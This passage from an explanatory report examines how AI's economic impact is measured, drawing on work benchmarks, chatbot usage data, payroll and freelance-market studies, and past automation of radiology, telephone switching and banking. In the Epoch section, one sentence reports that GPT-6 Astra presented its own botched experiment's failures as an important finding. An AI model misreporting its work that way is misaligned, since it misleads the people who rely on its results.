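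- Using the cheapest successful method for each project costs $100 + $10 + $50 + $1,400 = $1,560, a saving of 22%.

Mazeika and colleagues call the last measure "autoflation". It comes closest to the feasible share because it includes both quality and cost. But it leaves out money spent on failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects AI could do. If each failure cost $30, the saving would drop to 19%.

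Clients often won't know in advance whether AI will succeed. At Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8%, trying AI first on a $200 project would save an average of about $32 in freelancer's fees. The client would lose money on average unless the attempt and the time spent checking it cost less than that. On a $633 project, the limit would be $100. These figures hold only if AI's chance of success doesn't depend on the price of the project. A client who could pick out the likely successes would do much better.

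The RLI also doesn't count some savings. Its evaluators don't ask whether a client would accept a worse product for a tenth of the price, as many might for a simple logo. And if AI does most of a project but a freelancer has to finish it, the AI gets no credit, even if it saved the freelancer a week.

### Doing the work of a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do the jobs of Epoch's staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning research. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models attempted each task once, without human help.

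Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake might correct it in a few minutes once someone noticed it.

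In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general capabilities, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That record was therefore little help in judging whether AI could replace Epoch's researchers.

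Still, Epoch's results slightly understate what AI can replace there. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once AI masters it, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay low while AI takes over more of the work. A substitution threshold therefore needs a fixed task list.

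Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are also a weak basis for conclusions about office work in general. Epoch sets its own standards, and a firm that cared less about clear graphs might already have accepted some of the work Epoch rejected.

### Comparing AI with professionals blind

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes the design of OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed realistic tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then did the tasks. A third group of experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI, spending about an hour on each task.

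When GDPval launched in autumn 2025, human experts narrowly beat AI, though the margin varied greatly between industries. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to the best AI of late 2026. It is still useful for comparing test designs, because in that same autumn the best agent passed 2.5% of RLI projects.

GDPval is an individual-skill test that uses tasks from the economy. Each comparison is a judgment about whether a piece of the AI's work is better than an expert's. The worker who wins more comparisons may not be the one an employer would want. For example, an AI would win overall if it wrote better reports than the expert 60 times out of 100 and unusable ones the other 40 times. An employer who needed a usable report every time would still keep the expert, or at least pay someone to catch the unusable reports.

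The RLI also compares AI with one professional at a time, but it comes closer to measuring substitution because it tests AI on projects that clients actually bought. If an AI can deliver the whole project, the client doesn't need the freelancer for it. Mazeika and colleagues regard AI's near-parity on tasks such as writing and web search as evidence that it has large potential to augment human work, but not as a measure of whether it can complete whole projects.

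### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | Background information | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Well-defined physics calculations | In the question | Correct answer | 49 of 50 |
| GDPval | Tasks of four to seven hours | Chosen by the task's designer | Experts' blind preference | People narrowly ahead in 2025 |
| RLI | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | Brief and files supplied | A client would accept it | 15.8% |
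| Epoch | Eleven tasks from its staff's work | Partly left for AI to find | Same as for an employee | 65% of requirements, no product acceptable |

Much of the gap between Epoch's 65% and the RLI's 15.8% comes from counting different things. A product can meet most of its requirements and still be useless. Suppose a project has ten requirements, all of them essential, and AI's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. The chance that the product is acceptable is then the individual chance multiplied by itself ten times:

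| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of an acceptable product |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so AI would probably produce more acceptable products than this at the same average quality. But the pattern explains why good partial scores have so little economic effect at first. It also suggests that the effect could grow quickly, since raising the success rate on each requirement from 80% to 95% makes an acceptable product more than five times as likely.

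A task's length explains less about whether AI can do it than one might expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, developed a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The measure works in fields such as coding, where longer tasks are usually harder for AI.

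A model's time horizon, the project length at which it succeeds half the time, can't be measured on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) because success does not fall as projects get longer. If a model passes about 16% of two-hour projects and 16% of fifty-hour ones, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any length. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

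The slope of that curve matters to workers. If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can take AI from failing nearly all of an occupation's tasks to passing nearly all of them, whereas if the curve is flat, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. The RLI results fit the flat curve better, though success rates could still rise quickly over a few years.

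File formats and tools matter more. Mazeika and colleagues included 3D design, video, audio and architecture because earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where AI was already strong. Of the failed projects at launch, Scale Labs classified 46% as poor quality and 36% as incomplete. It also found problems such as corrupt files in 18%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, in 15%. Some projects had more than one problem. The early successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

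The mix of tasks can therefore change the average a lot. AI might be able to do far more than 15.8% of the work for an employer who mainly needs reports, and hardly any for one who needs architectural models. According to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that AI models scored below 25% on another set of professional tasks and averaged 2.6% on the hardest ones.

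### From a score to a share of the economy

None of these scores is an estimate of the feasible share. Freelance projects differ from ordinary jobs in ways that favour AI. The client has already written a brief, collected the files and separated the project from the rest of the firm's work, which Garicano, Li and Wu call unbundling. An employee often has to work out what a manager wants, ask colleagues and deal with the consequences for months.

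Other differences put AI at a disadvantage. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that were hard to evaluate in a web browser, including back-end software development, which AI does well. They also excluded physical work, customer service, tutoring and anything whose success takes a long time to judge. The final test covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and it isn't clear whether including the rest would raise or lower the score.

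The pay is unrepresentative too. The average project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. Weighting the projects by price would show how much of this freelance spending AI could replace, but it would still leave out lawyers, surgeons and managers, who earn a large share of a country's wages.

Other tests don't fill the gaps. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, matched 29 AI benchmarks to American occupations and found that they cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, or about 5%. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations, where work is easiest to grade, but only 12 of 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and library work.

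Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. This is sensible for tracking the most capable AI, and it may be more informative about strategic danger than a representative test. But AI could score high on it even if the feasible share is small, because the test deliberately leaves out large industries.

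Cost is the main obstacle to automating physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. These tasks take up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

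These figures give a rough estimate of how much work AI could do. If three-quarters of physical tasks take up 34% of working hours, all physical tasks take up about 45%, leaving 55% for everything else. If AI could do 15.8% of that remaining work at acceptable quality and lower cost, that plus the tiny contribution from robots would be about 9% of all working hours. The 15.8% is generous for jobs such as teaching and probably too low for programming, so 9% is only an illustration. Still, it shows that AI could hold records in mathematics while being far from Karnofsky's 50%.

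A model that scores low on paid work can still pose a strategic danger. Epoch found that models with publicly available weights struggled even with its well-defined tasks, yet Bogaart and colleagues report that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A malicious user can discard failed attempts and doesn't need a client to accept the result.

Scores are rising so quickly that it is hard to use them to predict when AI will cross a threshold. The best RLI score rose by about 13 percentage points in the eight months to July 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points, it would reach 50% in early 2028. But new technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success (passes divided by failures) grow by a constant factor in each period. Those odds rose about sevenfold over the same eight months, and at that rate the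 score would reach 50% in early 2027. Two data points with different budgets aren't enough to show which projection is right. Even the slower one reaches 50% in less than two years, whereas the Department of Labor takes four or five years to update O\*NET's account of what American workers do.

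## AI use and employment in practice

Tests on paid work measure what AI can deliver when given a project. Researchers use AI companies' conversation records to study what work people actually give to AI, and payroll and tax data to look for effects on jobs. By mid-2026, people were using AI for a wide range of work, but total employment had shown little effect. The clearest change is in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

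### What people bring to AI

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic uses Claude to classify anonymised transcripts, including by the O\*NET task involved and by whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal. It then links each task to the occupation whose workers usually do it. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to check a lease, the conversation may count towards the work of lawyers.

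People often use AI for tasks associated with other people's occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that such tasks accounted for 16.8% of work messages. Among work messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5%. Usage records are therefore better at showing which tasks people bring to AI than which workers use it. For example, a lawyer who never uses AI could lose business when a shopkeeper uses it for legal work.

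OpenAI also publishes data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for work. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts this use into 165 activities, such as programming and preparing teaching materials. Making decisions accounts for 21.6% of American work requests (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Claude's users differ, with coding making up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, according to The Decoder. Data from only one company could therefore give quite a wrong idea of what people use AI for.

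Anthropic (2026) distinguishes automation from augmentation by how much the user contributes. A conversation counts as automation if the user just gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", or only asks Claude to correct its output. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude.

The split between augmentation and automation depends heavily on the product. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, augmentation made up 52% of consumer conversations and automation 45%, according to *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work*. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation, compared with about half on its consumer site. By June 2026, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding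 agent, took a single prompt.

These labels describe conversations and don't show what happens to jobs. A copywriter who has Claude write a whole post has automated that task, but may keep the job and publish five times as many posts.

### From tasks in use to work performed

Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure" is the share of an occupation's tasks that people do with Claude. The January report found that 49% of occupations had seen AI used for at least a quarter of their tasks. A task counts once it appears in enough conversations, however rarely workers use AI for it, so observed exposure can be much higher than the share of work AI performs. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally long tasks and people sometimes use AI for five of them. Observed exposure is 25%, but if they use AI for those tasks one time in ten, AI performs 2.5% of the work. Korinek and colleagues make the same distinction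 when they estimate that AI performs a little over 1% of American work.

In January, Anthropic also calculated a version that weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Even so, it was proficient at large parts of some jobs, including data entry keyer and database architect.

Observed exposure falls well short of what AI could do. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than theoretical exposure, which covers everything a language model could in principle help with. Some of the shortfall in observed exposure arises because Claude's records leave out work that people do with ChatGPT or other systems. The rest includes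 work that AI can't yet do well enough and work that people haven't tried giving it.

Of these measures, the users' estimates are closest to a feasible share, although the question didn't mention cost. They are probably too high for the workforce as a whole. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and people with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

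### Young workers on American payrolls

The most closely watched employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and compares employment in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

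They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

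A change of this size can easily go unnoticed in total employment. The two most exposed groups contained about 57% of young workers, and young workers were less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be at most 0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10 = 1.2% of the sample's employment, spread over more than three years.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, so layoff counts would miss most of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two other studies that also found fewer people entering junior roles, one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger using résumés and job postings and one by Tucker using government records. They also cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in exposed jobs have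 faced more layoffs.

Pay has changed much less. Young people's starting pay, adjusted for inflation, shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, and Korinek and colleagues describe the wider evidence on starting wages as mixed. The ADP figures cover only base pay, so cuts to bonuses or commissions wouldn't show up. Still, fewer jobs at unchanged pay is the opposite of what Imas and colleagues' model of competing firms predicts, which is that pay falls first. Employers may be slow to change wages. Automating simple tasks may also make the remaining work more expert and better paid, while automating expert tasks does the reverse, so that the two effects roughly cancel out.

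Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and ADP now maintain a public dashboard that tracks these trends for 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, according to Fortune (2026).

### Interest rates, over-hiring, offshoring and education

ChatGPT appeared a few months after American interest rates began to rise, and just as technology firms were ending a hiring boom. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to require a degree and can often be done remotely. Any of these factors could have reduced junior hiring even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them by adjusting for how strongly each factor affects each occupation. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

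| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain the gap poorly. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work.

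The over-hiring explanation is partly right. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline could be a return to normal, but the other 17 left exposed occupations well below their relative position before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result, so the technology hiring boom can't explain much of the decline.

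Offshoring is harder to test because payroll records don't show whether a job has moved abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do remotely and therefore hard to offshore, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent relationship with AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with their payroll data.

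Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and the result could then be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't easily separate these possibilities, because no more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations.

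The ADP results also may not fully apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy between the sources.

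AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some office occupations, but the 19% figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of AI's effect on the economy.

### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

If AI caused the decline, the decline should have occurred mainly at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this because Statistics Denmark links survey answers to official records of everyone's jobs and pay. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers.

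One study compared how earnings, hours and hourly wages changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The estimated effects on all three were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for daily users.

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. They hired and lost early-career workers at about the same rates as other firms.

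This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in junior hiring, but it isn't conclusive. About 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison was partly between heavier and lighter users. Firms might also stop hiring juniors before they adopt AI, because they expect it to improve. A firm that uses AI well could also take customers from one that doesn't, and the job losses would then appear at the firm that lost customers. The records end in December 2024, before most companies had access to agents that could carry out long tasks alone.

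The Danish survey also shows how people can use AI heavily without any effect on employment. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Some people took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Users were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers, but too few switched to raise average earnings.

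Firms report a similar pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard cite surveys by Yotzov and colleagues in which many firms had adopted generative AI but few perceived much effect on employment or productivity.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. In those categories, a freelancer's education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to care less about who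 does the work once AI can do it decently.

Raw counts of job postings fell much further. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites data from the firm Vollna showing that Upwork postings in 2025 fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, while the whole market shrank by 19.1%, so AI can't have caused all of the entry-level decline unless it also caused the general one. Upwork's management has said that AI is reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less.

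*Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI produced with Upwork in November 2026, gives a more positive account, though both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), it found that postings for AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same line of work and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly AI-related contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

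So AI-related projects are larger but don't pay more per hour. The comparison can't show that AI made them larger, because clients may use AI for projects that would have been large anyway. It also leaves out jobs that clients did themselves with ChatGPT instead of posting them. OpenAI and Upwork's results could easily be consistent with the decline in small contracts, since AI may be removing work at the bottom of the market and adding some at the top.

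### Did exposure scores predict who lost out?

The exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, before most of the decline, predicted which young workers would fare worse. Employment of young workers has since risen in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed. The scores are useful for comparing groups of occupations, but they would have been a risky basis for advising someone against a particular career. They predicted almost nothing about workers over 30, and little about pay. In the Danish study, even actual chatbot use in exposed occupations had no measurable effect on hours.

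Measures based on use gave similar rankings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative scores, including one built from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each score, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10% to 13%.

Usage data were more closely related to employment when they distinguished automation from augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included each occupation's overall Claude use, automation share and augmentation share in one statistical model. Occupations one standard deviation above average in automation (a fairly large difference) had about 10% lower employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds. Overall use and augmentation had no clear effect on that age group. For workers over 40, augmentation was associated with employment gains of about 2%.

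These usage data date from 2025 and 2026, when the decline was well under way, so they help explain the decline but were not available to predict it. The same pattern would also appear if firms had cut junior staff first and then turned to AI to cover the work.

Neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether benchmark results predict job losses, but the freelance market allows a rough comparison. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which would suggest that clients were hiring almost as many freelancers as before. But the index doesn't count worse work that some clients would accept at a low enough price. On GDPval, AI came close to matching experts that same autumn, which would have suggested much larger job losses than any of these studies found. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) warns against treating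 technical ability as a forecast of displacement.

### Small effects, or the start of something steep

Korinek and colleagues say the muted employment totals could mean that AI's effects will remain small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme path. Current totals do little to show which is right, because the two paths barely diverge before 2028.

The employment gap among young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, an average increase of just under half a percentage point a month. Over the next 11 months it grew to 19%, or a little over a third of a point a month. During roughly those 11 months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The gap therefore widened at about the same pace as before, or slightly more slowly, while AI's abilities improved very quickly. This is evidence against the idea that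 jobs respond promptly to new abilities, though employers may need a year or two to react to a model, and the latest payroll data predate the models of autumn 2026.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain such delays with a general view they call "AI as Normal Technology". As with electricity, inventors first discover a method, companies then build products with it, and people and organisations have to learn to use those products and change their work around them. The last step is slow, so it limits the pace of change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They would therefore accept that transformative AI is coming, but deny that anyone can tell when it will arrive from AI passing a skill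 threshold.

In Denmark, chatbots have spread among workers faster than any earlier technology, yet after two years they had no effect on average earnings or hours. Employers seem to have been slower to reorganise work around the chatbots than to provide them.

But a chatbot is a tool, and the delay might be much shorter for AI that can act as a worker. Factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of electric motors, whereas an AI bookkeeper could read the same invoices, use the same software and report to the same manager as the person it replaced. Once one firm had made it work, thousands of others could rent copies. The AI could also do some of the adapting, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. If established firms adapted too slowly, new ones built around AI could take their customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that such start-ups are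 leaner and employ more senior staff. Their own data come mostly from larger firms and would tend to miss these start-ups.

This reply is convincing for remote work that a customer can easily check, and people already buy much of that work by the project. It is weaker where the law requires a responsible person or where mistakes are discovered only years later, because an AI worker would have to earn trust as slowly as any other. It also concerns a kind of AI worker that doesn't fully exist yet. In November 2026, none of the models that Epoch AI tried met the standard it sets for its own staff.

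Narayanan makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Much of it is about whether organisations would be as slow to adopt an AI that could join a firm like a new employee as they are to adopt other products, or whether such an AI would remove most of the causes of slow adoption. If it did, a skill threshold, competence at a whole job, would be a good predictor of disruption.

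### Building a threshold on observed data

Applying a threshold based on the share of all work that AI actually does requires data on AI use, because employment can stay flat while that share rises. For example, Danish workers who save an hour by using AI and spend it on other tasks still work the same hours, though AI now does some of their work. Records of conversations with AI can reveal this shift, but applying the threshold would require records from all the main AI providers and a measure of how much working time AI replaces, not just how many tasks it is used for. Each company currently publishes its own figures using its own categories.

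Employment data also arrive late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published payroll results within about two months, but Humlum and Vestergaard's latest paper came out in March 2026 with records that ended in December 2024, and several generations of models appeared in between. Usage records are available sooner, but they too cover only what people have already tried. If AI became able to do half the economy's work, neither kind of data would immediately show the change.

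Data on AI use and employment are also poor evidence of whether AI has passed an individual-skill threshold, since cheap AI can displace workers without matching their skill. They give little warning of strategic danger, because a model that has no customers yet won't show up in public usage records or payroll data.

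## Earlier cases of automation

It is too early to tell from employment data how AI will change the economy, but the outcomes of several earlier cases of automation are known. A forecaster could have applied either kind of threshold to those cases.

### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). He has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

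He was at least partly right about image analysis. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that outperform radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and 1,470 of the 7,469 radiology vacancies in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. In November 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* still described rising scan volumes and a staff shortage.

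One reason is that models often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Most models available in 2025 also looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to get through a day's work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

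Radiologists also do much more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation, the same hospitals could in principle manage with 64% as many radiologists. But if the number of scans then rose by 56%, they would need as many as before (0.64 × 1.56 = 1). Imaging per insured American rose by slightly more than that, 60%, between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems. Radiologists who read scans remotely all day probably spend more than 36% of their time on interpretation, so AI could replace more of their work.

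Rules and liability also favour keeping a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

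People in the field disagree about how much these rules are holding AI back. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", then argues that it isn't ready to do so at scale. Europe may provide a test. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September the company Vara received certification for AI to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. If hospitals there soon need fewer breast radiologists, the rules were probably a large part of what was holding AI back.

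The radiology boom is weak evidence that AI creates work for experts. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have increased demand anyway, and only about half of American radiologists use AI. The boom is much better evidence that AI that beats specialists on a benchmark may do little to reduce their employment for a decade.

### Telephone operators

Mechanical switching came much closer to eliminating a job. Telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard until new equipment let callers dial the number themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company archives and newspaper reports to date the change in American cities. It compares census results before and after the change in 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

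After two or three years of preparation, the telephone company could switch an exchange to dial service in a few minutes. The number of young women working there as operators promptly fell by 50% to 80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that did most of this work.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced what happened to the operators themselves by linking census records through family trees on a genealogy website, since women often changed their names when they married. Compared with similar women elsewhere, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census, ten years later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

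Young women who entered the labour market later did better. The share of them working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed, because more of them became secretaries or waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Overall employment changed by an estimated +0.03 points, with a 95% range of roughly −0.8 to +0.9, so the data can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced. Recovery seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when there was less new demand for young women's work.

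Most of this did not show in national figures. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and about 153,000 in 1940. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's Bell system, the largest network, had dials, but the network had grown, and callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work went to older, more experienced women, and the number of young operators fell by more than half.

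Each city changed over to mechanical switching quickly, but the country as a whole took decades. Inventors had developed the technology by the early 1890s, AT&T began recommending it for large cities in 1917, and the last Bell exchanges changed over in 1978. At first the equipment was no better or cheaper than operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, add that almost everything else AT&T did depended on how it connected calls, so it couldn't change that function in isolation.

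### Bank tellers

The economist James Bessen made bank tellers a popular example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he explains that cash machines reduced the number of tellers at an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

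By those figures, urban branches had about 7% fewer tellers in total (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Total teller employment still rose slightly over the longer period Bessen describes. American states were also relaxing their limits on where banks could operate, which was probably another reason for the new branches.

Teller employment fell after Bessen's data ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023. Customers had moved to online and mobile banking, and banks were closing branches. A banking app removes most of the reasons to visit a teller, even though it can't do everything a teller does. A forecaster who checked whether machines could match tellers at each of their tasks might have missed the decline, because customers stopped needing some of those tasks.

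### The 47% estimate

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) applied something like a substitution threshold to the whole American economy. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET measures of abilities that machines lacked, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Those above 70% accounted for 47% of employment.

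People often repeated this figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne claimed only that these occupations could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two", and they didn't estimate how many would be. Their method also rates each occupation as a whole, so either all bookkeepers in the country count as high risk or none do.

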